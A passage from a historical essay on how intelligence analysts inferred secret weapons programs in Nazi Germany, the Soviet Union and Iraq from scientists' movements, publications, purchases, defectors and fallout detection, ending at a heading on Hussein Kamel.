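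American security officers expected questions about people. Wellerstein (2013), in *Heisenberg's Dresden story*, quotes a note by Groves about German agents whom the Americans caught in 1944 as soon as they arrived. Groves wrote the false messages that went back to Germany in their names. His staff wanted to report that the United States was doing no atomic work and that all the people who might have done it were busy on something else, "I think radar". Groves overruled them, and his messages admitted to a small academic effort and named universities and scientists that had no connection to the project. This could have backfired, Wellerstein points out, because a German physicist might have wondered why the list left out Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe, but nobody in Germany seems to have asked.

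### Physicists who left for radar

The radar story would have been believable because it was true of many American physicists. Radar was urgent and a much safer choice than uranium. As Wellerstein puts it, half-perfected radar is still useful, but a half-perfected atomic bomb does not work. In April 1941 James Conant, a chemist who helped run American war research, wrote that he would hate to see too many of the country's few able people committed to uranium.

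Edwin McMillan's career shows how this would have misled an observer. He and another Berkeley scientist reported the discovery of neptunium in June 1940, and in November he left for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to work on radar. A foreign physicist who noticed that he had vanished months after publishing a result so useful for a bomb would probably have concluded, wrongly, that he was building one. McMillan did join the bomb project about two years later, but he had already disappeared from his university and from the journals, so his absence would not have revealed the move. Even knowing which specialists had left together might not have helped, because radar needed many of the same people as a bomb.

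### Peierls and the lecture lists

Peierls looked for missing physicists in Germany and found very few. In the American Institute of Physics recording *Rudolf Peierls talks about working with intelligence officers*, he says that British intelligence approached him through an intermediary "quite early on" and asked how to find out what Germany was doing. He suggested checking whether the people most likely to be involved were away from their universities or receiving many visitors. He put Heisenberg at the top of his list. The reply was that Heisenberg had lectured in Cambridge in 1939 and that the British had no record of his ever leaving Britain.

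Peierls was horrified and decided to do his own intelligence work from publications. His main source was the *Physikalische Zeitschrift*, a German journal that listed the physics lectures at every German university each semester. He trusted the lists because students would have noticed if nobody was giving a listed lecture. He could see from them whether each physicist was still at the usual university and teaching the usual subjects, and practically all of them were. He says a similar list for Britain or the United States would have looked very different, and not only because of atomic energy.

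Then Peierls looked at the exceptions. Heisenberg was not lecturing. A student in Leipzig, where Heisenberg was a professor, published what was obviously a thesis and thanked another physicist, Friedrich Hund, for his help. The subject would have interested Heisenberg, so Peierls inferred that he was away or too busy. Heisenberg had also given a formal lecture, in Vienna as Peierls remembered it, which contained nothing new. Peierls concluded that Heisenberg "was up to something".

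Peierls found more names in the *Physikalische Berichte*, a journal that printed summaries of other people's papers. He guessed that the physicists summarizing papers on nuclear physics and isotope separation were working on those subjects themselves. One of them was Karl Wirtz. Wirtz and Heisenberg were both among the ten scientists at Farm Hall, so Peierls had correctly identified at least two people in the program. He admits that he missed others. His overall impression was of "some mild work going on, but no crash program".

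Histories often credit part of this work to Klaus Fuchs, Peierls's assistant, who was also spying for the Soviet Union, but Peierls does not mention him in the recording. Peierls also gives no dates for his conclusions and does not say what officials did with them.

The lists showed that a professor was teaching, but not what he did for the rest of the week, and they left out engineers in industry. Part-time research at a university could therefore go unnoticed. A German Los Alamos would have been much harder to hide, because it would have taken dozens of physicists away from their lecture rooms at once.

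### Why Groves was not reassured

American fears of a German bomb had little to do with intelligence. Germans had discovered fission and, according to HistoryNet, had quickly repaired a Norwegian heavy-water plant after Allied attacks. Newspapers made the danger sound greater. In 1940 the *New York Times* reported that Germany had ordered close to 200 leading scientists to work only on uranium, with almost unlimited resources. Lecture lists showing nearly every physicist in his normal place are hard to reconcile with that report.

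Fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942. In June Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. According to Wellerstein's Nuclear Secrecy Blog, Compton had no intelligence about German work and assumed that the Germans were as clever and well informed as his own colleagues. The Germans did understand the possibilities, but at about the time of Compton's warning they decided that a bomb would take too much effort and that nobody else was likely to build one during the war either.

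By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German program was making no real progress toward a bomb. It had a spy, the chemist Paul Rosbaud, inside the scientific publisher Springer, and it saw no sign of the industry a bomb would need. It could also easily account for Heisenberg's movements, which would be odd if he were leading a crash program. Peierls's lecture lists supported the same conclusion, but it is unclear how much they influenced it.

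The British passed their conclusion to the Americans. Groves replied in January 1944 that he agreed a German weapon was unlikely, and that the "indirect and negative evidence" supported this. But he would not treat the conclusion as final until someone had explained away German scientists' early interest in the problem and the continuing reports that Germany had enough raw material.

Some numbers, again invented, make Groves's position easier to understand. Suppose an analyst in 1942 thinks there is a 50% chance that Germany has a crash program to build an atomic bomb. If it does, there is only a 5% chance that most of its physicists are still at their desks. If it doesn't, the chance is 50%, since radar work or the army might have taken them anyway. Finding them at their desks has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 and lowers the probability of a program from 50% to about 9%. Finding them gone has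 a ratio of 1.9 and raises it only to about 66%. Physicists in their usual places are therefore much stronger evidence than missing physicists. But a 9% chance of a German bomb program was still far too high for Groves to ignore.

The 5% in this example also depends on how many people it takes to build a bomb, and in 1942 nobody had built one. If a small team could do it, most German physicists would keep their usual posts whether or not there was a program, and the lecture lists would be almost no evidence either way. Wellerstein mentions the fear that the Germans had stumbled on an easier method. As the Manhattan Project grew, its leaders learned how large the job was and how hard it would be to miss a German equivalent. Peierls's observation therefore became better evidence between 1942 and 1944, even if the lecture lists never changed.

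Wellerstein argues that Groves also had little reason to resolve the uncertainty about Germany, because the possibility of a German bomb could justify nearly anything. Other officials did change their tone. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told members of Congress in February 1944 that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy. In June he told some of the same people that it *had been* in one.

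### The Alsos mission

To settle the matter, the Americans sent scientists and intelligence officers into Europe behind the advancing troops. They called the mission Alsos, which is Greek for "groves". Groves was furious when he found out, according to the Nuclear Museum, but kept the name because changing it would have drawn attention to it.

The movements of physicists helped Alsos decide where to look. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, followed a few clues through France and Holland to the University of Strasbourg. According to HistoryNet, the Nazis had installed several leading scientists there and ordered new equipment for nuclear research. Alsos reached the city in November 1944. The scientists it captured there would not talk. Its main target, Weizsäcker, was away in Germany, but The Concord Review's *A German Bomb* (2023) reports that he had left his papers, calculations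 and letters behind.

The papers were far more useful than knowing where Weizsäcker was. Goudsmit used them, along with laboratory inspections, interviews and tests of river water for radioactivity, to conclude at the end of November that Germany had no atomic bomb and was not likely to have one in a reasonable time. He wanted further confirmation, and Groves seems not to have been fully convinced either.

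Around this time the Americans also sent Moe Berg, a former baseball player working for their intelligence service, to hear Heisenberg lecture in Zurich. Berg, who carried a gun, came away thinking that Heisenberg was not working on a bomb, but the Nuclear Secrecy Blog doubts that one man's impression would have convinced Groves.

Some members of Alsos were still worried well into 1945. On 13 March the astronomer Gerard Kuiper wrote in a letter that the Allies could still lose the war if Germany developed "certain high explosives" in time. He may have meant an atomic bomb, though he did not name one. Rider Institute's *Forgotten Creators* (2025) reproduces the letter.

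Only one scientist, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos once it was clear that Germany was not a rival in building the bomb. Groves got final proof of this in the spring of 1945, when Alsos seized the remaining German equipment and scientists. Wellerstein notes that the German program had still not got as far as the American one had by the end of 1942.

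## How well did the West read the Soviet nuclear and biological programs?

By 1947 American and British intelligence knew which German scientists were helping the Soviet atomic program, where several of them lived, and what a factory in East Germany was making for it. Yet from 1948 the CIA estimated that the first Soviet bomb would most probably come in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. The West did worse with biological weapons. From the early 1970s the Soviet Union built up a secret program that employed tens of thousands of people, and Western governments had only a vague idea of it until the director of one of its institutes defected in 1989.

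### Letters from the German scientists

At the end of the war the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain all took scientists from Germany. In June 1945 British intelligence reported that Nikolaus Riehl, whose company had made uranium metal for the German program, had left for the USSR with six colleagues. Gustav Hertz, a Nobel laureate in physics, flew to Moscow soon afterwards. Lowenhaupt, who had spent two decades in atomic intelligence, recalled in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, a 1967 article for the CIA's internal journal, that the Soviets were hiring many hundreds of Germans for all sorts of programs. A scientist's departure therefore meant little by itself. But analysts knew the specialties of the best-known recruits, and by the end of 1945 they could identify well over a hundred technicians grouped under a few leading scientists for atomic work.

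The names did not show what each group was working on or where, but letters home helped with both. Soviet censors made the scientists use a single return address, Post Box 1037P in Moscow, which hid their location but showed that they belonged to one organization. Then in October 1946 a letter from Riehl to his former secretary arrived with the postmark of Elektrostal, a town about 60 kilometres east of Moscow.

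Adolf Krebs, a German physicist who defected, soon explained what Riehl was doing there. The Soviets had flown Krebs to Moscow without his consent to interview him for a job, then taken him to Elektrostal, where Riehl's group was producing uranium metal in quantity. When he turned the job down, they let him go home to East Germany, and he fled to the West. After several scientists had done the same, the Soviets stopped telling East Germans anything about the work.

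The analysts became very good at finding clues in what the censors let through. In 1951 the British wanted to find a group of radiation biologists under Hans Born, whose letters said a lot about the weather. They compared the descriptions with weather charts for the same days, and after about a dozen comparisons only one stretch of the Ural Mountains matched them all. One letter described a journey to join the group, with a day's stop in a city that had an underground railway, which could only be Moscow. Using railway timetables, the British then placed the group within 20 miles of Kyshtym, the site of the reactor that had made the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb. By then the Soviets had already had the bomb for two years.

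This was clever work, but it followed Germans on the edge of the program. A later CIA report found that the Soviets kept them under constant guard, seldom showed them Soviet data, and took very few ideas directly from them. Riehl's uranium work was an important exception. The Soviets never used most of the isotope-separation methods that the Germans studied on the Black Sea coast.

The letters were most useful for preparing interviews. Under Operation Dragon, which the National Security Archive (2018) describes as a joint British and American effort, intelligence officers worked out whom to approach when the scientists came home. The last atomic specialists returned to East Germany in 1955. Riehl defected when he learned that he could not keep the proceeds of his Stalin Prize. He and others described the uranium processes in detail. Lowenhaupt thought that without the Germans' information,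 which had taken ten years to get, the CIA could not have understood its later spy-plane photographs of Soviet uranium plants.

### What Soviet journals could show

The CIA analysts who followed the Soviet bomb program were mostly physicists and engineers, many of them from the Manhattan Project's intelligence section. According to Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005), they first hoped to track the program through published papers but soon gave up. Soviet scientists had stopped discussing atomic energy openly during the war, and secrecy rules became much stricter after 1945.

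*Academic science and secrecy in the late Stalin period*, by Bukharin and Karpyuk, describes how Soviet secrecy rules changed in 1947. Under the old rules, from 1926, a discovery became a state secret only if a designated government body said so. On 8 June 1947 the government reversed this, making research in every area of science, technology and economics secret until it was finished and cleared for publication. A second decree the next day dealt with punishments. In July the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, closed the foreign-language editions of three scientific journals because they gave foreign intelligence services a complete picture of Soviet achievements. From September the Russian articles no longer carried English abstracts.

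Soviet secrecy rules covered even Buddhist studies and classical philology. In 1948 Sergei Vavilov, the physicist who headed the Academy of Sciences, complained to Stalin that secrecy was preventing the publication of current work in physics, including research on cosmic rays. An American who found no Soviet papers on some branch of nuclear physics could learn almost nothing from the gap, because the papers would have been missing whether or not the subject mattered to a bomb. Their absence had a likelihood ratio of about 1. Flerov had been able to notice the American physicists' silence, but the Soviet government withheld so much that no single gap stood out.

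Some Soviet science still reached the West. In August 1947 the CIA began summarizing every article in the Soviet journals it could get. Bagnall reports in *The Exploitation of Russian Scientific Literature for Intelligence Purposes* that it found a surprising amount on research in progress but virtually nothing on how anyone was applying it. A CIA field report's claim in March 1948 that no useful scientific information of any kind was coming out of the country therefore seems to have been an exaggeration. The Soviets then relaxed their secrecy. American intelligence could get 87 scientific journals in 1952, 165 in 1954 and 328 by 1956, and information related to atomic energy and missiles began to appear in them.

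In 1947 and 1948 a Moscow chemist, Dmitriy Petrov, openly published research on "skeleton catalysts", a kind of porous metal. The CIA learned why this research mattered only in 1949, when a defector it called Gong explained that he had worked for Petrov on porous metal membranes for enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion. In this process, a uranium gas passes through very fine pores, and the lighter molecules get through slightly faster. Petrov's method of making catalysts was the same as the one Gong described for membranes, and the pores were about the right size.

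Ordinary public records also revealed the address of missing scientists. A 1944 newspaper clipping gave a street address in west Moscow for "Laboratory No. 2 of the Academy of Sciences". CIA staff rearranged the whole 1951 Moscow telephone directory by number and address, and found several hundred people, including Kurchatov and Flerov, listed under that laboratory's three telephone numbers.

### Calcium from Bitterfeld

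The best evidence about the scale of the Soviet nuclear program came from a chemical plant. In December 1946 an engineer from Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, told the Americans in Berlin that his plant had begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day. Riehl's company had used calcium during the war to turn uranium oxide into uranium metal. In *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, Lowenhaupt calls the report the lead he and his colleagues had been waiting for.

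By mid-January they had confirmed that the Soviets wanted 30 tons a month, so pure that the plant had to distil it. The purity was important because traces of boron and a few other elements in reactor fuel absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction. American and British officers then checked what other uses there were for so much calcium. During the war Bitterfeld had made about 5 tons a month of a less pure grade for radio tubes, and German industry had used calcium alloys in railway bearings. American firms made 3 to 5 tons a *year* for non-atomic purposes. Nobody had an innocent use for 30 tons a month of distilled calcium, so the calcium had a very high likelihood ratio.

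In July 1947 a source inside the plant supplied a shipping document for three railway cars of calcium bound for Elektrostal. Letters and a defector had already placed Riehl in the town, and the document showed that it had a factory as well as a laboratory. Spies also obtained samples of the calcium, which an American laboratory found pure enough for making reactor fuel.

The analysts could now estimate Soviet output, since thirty tons of calcium was enough to make about 60 tons of uranium metal. In a report of 1 June 1947 they inferred that the Soviets seemed to be building two plutonium reactors with a combined power of 500 megawatts. But they believed that the Soviets had only 514 tons of uranium oxide and another 2,200 tons of uranium in the ground, too little for such a project. They concluded that the project was going badly and had fuelled at most a very small experimental reactor.

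The ore figures came from prewar geological surveys and were too low. By 1946 the Soviets were mining deposits in the Urals of which Western analysts had no direct evidence. Lowenhaupt, one of the analysts, blames "hubris". It never occurred to them, he writes, that the Soviets might have planned their factories properly and that the American ore estimate might be wrong. Steury suggests that analysts trained in science were also uncomfortable with information from spies. If so, they misjudged which evidence was firmer, since the calcium showed what the Soviets were buying and the surveys showed only where someone had looked for uranium before the war.

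### An estimate that got worse

The CIA's first estimate, in October 1946, put the first Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947 the agency doubted that the Soviets would have a bomb before 1953. In July 1948 it gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. Steury points out that the estimates became more precise and less accurate as the analysts did more work. The agency repeated the mid-1953 date on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test. According to Burr (2009), its estimates office repeated it again on 20 September, when other American officials had almost finished analysing the debris from the explosion.

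Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, told a congressional committee that his agency had been wrong by only "a few months", counting from mid-1950. The error was nearly four years if counted from the date the CIA had considered most probable, and one senator called it a "very bad mis-estimate".

The dates suggest that American experience was a very good guide to the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb, although Steury argues that it was a poor guide to the Soviet timetable. The Americans took about 31 months from their first experimental reactor, in December 1942, to their first test. The report of June 1947 assumed that the Soviets had only just reached the same stage, added the American interval, and got January 1950. The first Soviet reactor had started on Christmas Day 1946, and the test came 32 months later. The analysts had the pace about right but put the start about six months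 too late. They could have corrected this from the new, more realistic purity requirements for calcium that Bitterfeld received in February 1947, which Lowenhaupt later realised reflected experience with a working reactor. The much larger error in the "most probable" date came from adding delays for shortages of ore and equipment, which did not hold the Soviets back as expected.

The CIA also believed until at least 1950 that the Soviets had gained nothing from spying on the Manhattan Project, though Burr says that espionage saved them a year or two. The estimates office was busy with other matters, such as the Berlin blockade, and none of the roughly 80 estimates it wrote between 1946 and 1949 was specifically about the Soviet bomb.

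Houghton judges that American atomic intelligence on the Soviet Union failed in collection, analysis and dissemination, which is too harsh on the collection at Bitterfeld. Lowenhaupt claims that by 1948 the British knew as much about the technical side of the calcium operation there as the Russians did. Collection inside the Soviet Union was much poorer, and nobody there was reporting on the reactor or the bomb.

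### Debris over the Pacific

The United States learned of the test from radioactive particles in the air. An atomic bomb that explodes above ground turns into hot vapour, which condenses into radioactive particles that the wind can carry for thousands of miles. Fission produces a characteristic mixture of radioactive isotopes, and each decays at its own known rate. A laboratory can measure the proportions left in a sample to tell that fission took place and roughly when.

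In September 1947 General Eisenhower, then Army Chief of Staff, made the air force responsible for detecting foreign atomic explosions. Weather planes began carrying filter papers on their regular flights. On 3 September 1949 one of the planes flew from Japan to Alaska, and a filter paper it had exposed for three hours at 18,000 feet gave 85 counts a minute on a radiation counter. Northrup and Rock report in the CIA's internal journal that this was 35 counts above the alarm threshold.

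It was the detection system's 112th alert. The previous 111 had all had natural causes, so the alert alone was very weak evidence, but it was easy to check. The air force sent out more planes, which found much more radioactivity. The CIA's *Report of Surveilance* (1949), dated 9 September, still listed volcanic activity and gases from the American plutonium plant at Hanford among the possible causes. Laboratory analysis ruled these out. A private company, Tracerlab, found fresh fission products in the filters, the Los Alamos laboratory confirmed the result on a separate sample, and British planes collected debris north of Scotland. Rainwater that the US Navy had been collecting in Alaska and Washington supported the same conclusion. By 19 September analysts had concluded that the Soviets had exploded a plutonium bomb between 27 and 30 August. President Truman announced it on the 23rd.

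In *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, Holloway thinks the Soviet test might have remained secret if the detection system had not been ready in time. The Soviet government had not announced the test, and Burr says Stalin did not know the Americans could detect it.

The search for German scientists may have contributed to this success. Lowenhaupt says its early results did much to persuade the air force to start watching for a Soviet test two years before anyone expected one. Holloway credits Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission, who pressed hard for a detection system. Both may be right, since Strauss had to persuade others that a Soviet bomb was worth looking for. The scientists' movements were poor evidence of when the Soviets would have a bomb, but they were a good reason to build a system that could detect a test whenever it happened.

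### A weapons program inside a civilian industry

A biological weapon is made from a culture of bacteria or viruses rather than uranium, and the tanks that grow the culture can also make vaccines or antibiotics. Nobody can detect a test of one from across the Pacific. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons, but did not provide for inspectors.

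The Soviet Union signed the convention and then, in 1973 and 1974, set up Biopreparat. Officially, Biopreparat was a civilian organization that made medical and agricultural products, and some of its plants did make them. Its main purpose was to develop biological weapons for the Soviet military, which also had its own laboratories. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's first deputy director, later estimated that it employed more than 30,000 people and that the whole Soviet program employed about 60,000. The larger figure is roughly half the workforce of the Manhattan Project, and the Soviets kept their program secret for much longer.

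The West got its clearest early warning of the Soviet biological program by chance, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in April 1979 in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals where the army had a biological laboratory. Émigré publications reported the outbreak, and in March 1980 the US government asked Moscow for an explanation. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak from the laboratory, but people can catch anthrax from infected animals, and the Soviets controlled the medical evidence. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the US government on the outbreak, still thought the meat explanation plausible in 1988.

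The question was settled only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Two local pathologists had kept tissue samples and notes hidden from the authorities, and these showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria. Meselson took a team to the city, and *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979*, published in *Science* in 1994, mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip that was downwind of the laboratory on Monday 2 April 1979. Animals had died in villages farther along the same line.

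Even an analyst who was certain in 1980 that there had been a leak would have learned about only one military laboratory, which could have been part of a small army program left over from before the convention. Nothing about the outbreak pointed to a network of civilian institutes.

### Pasechnik and Alibek

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, exposed that network when he defected to Britain during a trip to Paris in October 1989. He told British intelligence that Biopreparat was a cover for weapons work and that its scientists were developing antibiotic-resistant strains of plague. Because plague spreads from person to person, it is a poor weapon for a battlefield that the attacker's own troops may have to cross. The British therefore inferred that the Soviets were preparing to attack whole populations.

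The British and Americans could compare Pasechnik's account with older suspicions about particular sites, but they needed to see inside the buildings. After private protests to Mikhail Gorbachev, a joint team visited four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. They found chambers for testing clouds of germs and more production equipment than vaccine research seemed to need. At an institute in Siberia, a researcher told them that the staff were working with smallpox, although the World Health Organization had restricted the virus to one laboratory in Moscow and one in Atlanta. Their hosts insisted that everything was defensive. The visit supported Pasechnik's account but did not prove it, because equipment for testing a vaccine against airborne germs can also test a weapon.

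Alibek had been one of those hosts. He moved to the United States in 1992 and told the Americans that his side had lied. He knew far more than Pasechnik about the organization as a whole, and he had run its anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan was now independent, so Americans could check that part of his story. When they entered the plant in 1995, they found 20,000-litre fermenters. Later expeditions found living anthrax spores in the soil of an Aral Sea island where the Soviet military had tested germ weapons.

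Alibek is less reliable on subjects outside his own work. In his memoir, *Biohazard* (1999), he dated the Sverdlovsk leak to a Friday at the end of March, but the victims' locations and the weather records point to the following Monday. Drawing on old medical records he had studied as a student, he also suggested that the Soviets had used tularemia, a bacterial disease, as a weapon near Stalingrad in 1942. Croddy and Krčálová argued in *Military Medicine* in 2001 that a natural epidemic was more likely. Alibek claimed that Soviet scientists had worked on combining smallpox with Ebola, which Peter Jahrling, a leading American army virologist, dismissed as fantasy. Nobody has been able to check his claims about large military stocks of smallpox, because Russia has never let foreign inspectors into the relevant military laboratories. His business interests in defences against germ weapons gave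 critics another reason for caution, but he acquired them after he talked to the CIA in 1992, and they don't account for the fermenters at Stepnogorsk.

### Why so many people went unnoticed

The program's sixty thousand people were easy to overlook in a country with more than a million scientific workers. Many were technicians, guards and production staff who would never have published. Some of the scientists also had no public career before they joined. Alibek joined in 1975, straight from medical school, so foreign readers could not have noticed that he had stopped publishing.

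Others kept up a public career. Igor Domaradskij, a plague specialist who worked in the program, describes in his memoir *Biowarrior* the official "legends", or cover stories, used to explain secret research as innocent work. Biopreparat's institutes could publish harmless results on vaccines and microbes, and a microbiologist working at a vaccine institute looked ordinary, while a physicist's move to a closed city that appeared on no map was much harder to explain.

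Western analysts also had reasons not to expect such a program. The United States had given up biological weapons in 1969, partly because its leaders saw little military use for them compared with nuclear weapons, and analysts could easily assume that Soviet generals agreed. This mirror-imaging made a Soviet program seem less likely from the start, so analysts needed stronger evidence to conclude that one existed.

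Some people warned of Soviet biological weapons work before 1989. In 1984 the *Wall Street Journal* published a series by William Kucewicz that accused the Soviets of using genetic engineering to make weapons. He relied largely on émigré scientists, and many specialists did not believe him. But no public account says that a fall in Soviet publications revealed Biopreparat before Pasechnik did. In 2008 *Good Bugs, Bad Bugs* proposed comparing publications with numbers of scientists, which would have been difficult in the 1980s. Analysts could count the papers from a Soviet institute they knew about, but they did not know how many scientists worked there, and they did not know that some institutes existed.

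## What did defectors reveal about Iraq, and what did they get wrong?

When the Gulf War ended in February 1991, Western governments knew that Iraq wanted nuclear weapons but had missed the largest part of its effort to get them. An Iraqi engineer who fled that spring told the Americans about it, and inspectors soon found the equipment. In 1995 the general who had run Iraq's weapons programs correctly told UN officials that Iraq had destroyed its stocks, but the public did not hear about this until shortly before the United States invaded in 2003. It did so partly because another Iraqi engineer had described germ factories mounted on trucks, which did not exist.

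### An obsolete way to enrich uranium

Iraq relied mainly on calutrons, which use magnets to separate uranium isotopes. A calutron vaporizes a uranium compound, gives the atoms an electric charge and shoots them through a vacuum between the poles of a huge magnet, which bends their path into an arc. The path of the lighter uranium-235 atoms curves slightly more sharply than that of the uranium-238 atoms, so collectors at the end of the arc can catch them separately.

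The Manhattan Project built more than 1,100 calutrons and used them to enrich the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. They were slow and used enormous amounts of electricity, so after the war the United States stopped using them for weapons and saw little reason to keep them secret. *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* (Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues, 2008) reports that the technical details became public between 1946 and 1956. Iraq could therefore copy a proven method with much less foreign help than centrifuges would have needed.

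Western analysts were watching for centrifuges, which industrial countries were then building. Erkman and colleagues quote David Albright and Mark Hibbs, two specialists on the Iraqi program, who wrote in 1992 that Western intelligence had followed the centrifuge work and missed the calutrons completely. This was mirror-imaging again, and it also weakened American export controls, which covered centrifuge parts but not calutron parts as such. In 1990, customs let a New York company ship Iraq four large power supplies suitable for calutrons without any review. Iraq also ordered ready-machined iron for the calutron magnets from Europe, according to exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*.

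In 1992 Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, estimated that the nuclear program had employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and had cost between $5 billion and $10 billion. But Iraq later declared only about 1.3 kilograms of weakly enriched uranium from all its calutrons. That contains less than 70 grams of uranium-235, and a bomb takes many kilograms. Iraq planned two identical plants with 90 calutrons each. When the war came, only eight of the large machines were running at the first plant, Tarmiya, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq’s Nuclear Weapon Program Profile*. Calutrons give off conspicuous heat only when many run at once, so there was not yet much for a satellite to detect.

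### Jafar and the visitor to CERN

Jafar Dhia Jafar, the physicist who ran the calutron program, had trained in Birmingham and worked at Imperial College London and at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory in Geneva. He published 12 papers in the open literature between 1967 and 1976, and one from 1975 listed his new address at the Nuclear Research Institute in Baghdad.

Jafar's papers then stopped, but anyone who noticed could easily have explained it, because he had left the accelerators he used for his research and become an official. By 1979 he was vice-chairman of Iraq's Atomic Energy Commission and was dealing with France over Osirak, a reactor that Iraq was buying openly.

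He really did disappear the next time, in early 1980, when the regime arrested him after he spoke up for a jailed colleague, Hussain al-Shahristani. It held him for about 20 months, then put him in charge of enrichment after Israel bombed Osirak in June 1981. Someone abroad who took his absence as a sign of secret weapons work would have been wrong in 1980 and right by the end of 1981, even though the evidence was the same.

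No one is known to have inferred Iraq's nuclear weapons program from missing papers before 1991. Iraq had published so little nuclear physics that a drop would have been hard to notice. The war with Iran, from 1980 to 1988, was also an obvious explanation for engineers disappearing into military factories. Many of the program's scientists had studied abroad, but so had scientists in every other branch of Iraqi industry, so foreign study didn't distinguish them.

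Andre Gsponer, a young physicist at CERN, did recognise a different personnel signal at the time. In the spring of 1979 an Iraqi engineer arrived at the laboratory, said that Jafar had sent him, and asked detailed questions about how it had built one unusual magnet. He said Iraq might use such a magnet to store energy, but that would have required a superconducting magnet, which this was not. Gsponer, who worked on the same experiment, heard about the visit and realised that the magnet's six gaps could hold six calutron tanks. He concluded that Iraq wanted to enrich uranium.

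Gsponer drafted a paper on new routes to nuclear weapons for an international conference in 1980. He wrote in one sentence that Iraq had recently shown a strong interest in large magnets. He cut the chapter with that sentence before sending the paper to the delegates, partly because he feared for himself and his former colleagues. Israeli agents had blown up parts for Iraq's Osirak reactor in a French warehouse the year before.

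This account needs some caution because Gsponer co-wrote it and first told the story publicly in 1995, when Iraq's calutrons were already famous. Erkman and colleagues also argue that Western governments let the program continue because it was useful to them, but their evidence doesn't support so large a claim. The physicist who answered the engineer's questions thought the visit unimportant, since the information was in the open literature. Iraq eventually chose another magnet design. Still, Gsponer guessed correctly, and like Flerov, he could do so only because he knew the subject well enough to see what was odd.

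### The engineer and the documents

The Americans may have got their first hint of the calutrons from Western hostages whom Iraq had held near nuclear sites and released in December 1990. According to one official, particles collected from the hostages pointed to calutrons, but nobody considered this conclusive. The engineer later arrived and told the Americans that Iraq had been building calutrons since the 1980s, and he knew many of the sites. He had trained abroad and gone back to Iraq in May 1990 to get his family out, and the authorities had pressed him into the nuclear program.

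David Kay, who led several of the inspections, recalls in Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* that Iraq's first declaration, on 19 April 1991, listed no forbidden nuclear material. During the IAEA's first inspection, in May, inspectors found the reactor fuel that Iraq had always declared, some of it buried in farmland for safety, and Iraqi staff helped them measure it. "The initial omens looked good," two of the inspectors wrote in the IAEA Bulletin (1992). But someone had removed the records from two buildings and razed one of the buildings.

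In June, acting on American intelligence, inspectors went to a barracks where Iraq had hidden calutron parts. Iraqi officers kept the inspectors out for three days while trucks took the parts away. At a second site, on 28 June, the inspectors climbed a water tower and filmed more than 60 trucks leaving. The film showed calutron equipment. They chased the convoy until the Iraqis fired over their heads. On 7 July Iraq admitted to three secret enrichment programs.

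The engineer's testimony was excellent on the machines and their locations, but apparently much worse on how much enriched uranium they had produced. Newspapers reported him as saying that Iraq had 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. It isn't clear that he said this, but American officials familiar with his testimony told reporters that he had no first-hand knowledge of the output. One compared him to a car worker who fits one component and tells people how fast the car will go. In July, UN inspectors put the maximum at 3 kilograms, assuming the machines had run almost perfectly for two years.

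A later defector's knowledge was more valuable because he knew where the papers were. *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*, a press report republished by the Wisconsin Project, quotes a Pentagon official who said the man's tip had led inspectors to a particular room in a Baghdad office building. They went there in September 1991 and found records of work on an implosion bomb. Iraqi guards surrounded them in the car park for four days rather than let them leave with the documents. The program's own staff had written the records, so nobody had to rely on the defector's word.

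### Seventeen tonnes of growth medium

The biological program was much harder to find through its people because there were too few of them for journal readers to notice their absence. By Iraq's later account, which the UN could not fully verify, ten people worked on it at the end of 1985 and about 18 at its main laboratory a few years later. Eight workers with one 450-litre tank produced botulinum toxin at another site for most of 1988.

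Iraq's purchases exposed its biological weapons program. The Security Council had created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. In a report to the United Nations on 10 April 1995, UNSCOM said that a single Iraqi purchasing office had imported nearly 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow microbes, in 1988. Iraq said the medium was for diagnostic tests in hospitals. But its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the order would have lasted them almost two centuries, and the manufacturers guaranteed the medium for only four or five years.

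Other details made the hospital explanation even less likely. Hospitals buy medium in packages of up to a kilogram because it spoils soon after opening, but Iraq's had come in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. The order left out the types that hospitals use most and included types suitable for anthrax and botulinum. UNSCOM could account for about 22 tonnes. Iraq said the other 17 tonnes had gone to provincial hospitals, and that rioters had destroyed all of it after the war, along with the paperwork. Iraq produced delivery documents, then admitted that it had "recreated" them.

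Inspectors also doubted Iraq's account of Al Hakam, a plant that supposedly made animal feed. Iraq had fitted the plant's animal house with filters meant for infectious work and had let no foreign contractor visit. It had never announced the plant, though it now called it one of the largest of its kind in the world. UNSCOM also interviewed more than 50 Iraqis, according to its account on the Federation of American Scientists website. It firmly concluded that Iraq had produced biological weapons.

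Iraq admitted to having had an offensive biological program before Hussein Kamel defected, contrary to the common story that a defector revealed it. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) records that Iraq admitted on 1 July 1995 that the program had produced two agents in quantity. Iraq still denied having put them into weapons. Kamel left Baghdad on 7 August.

### Hussein Kamel

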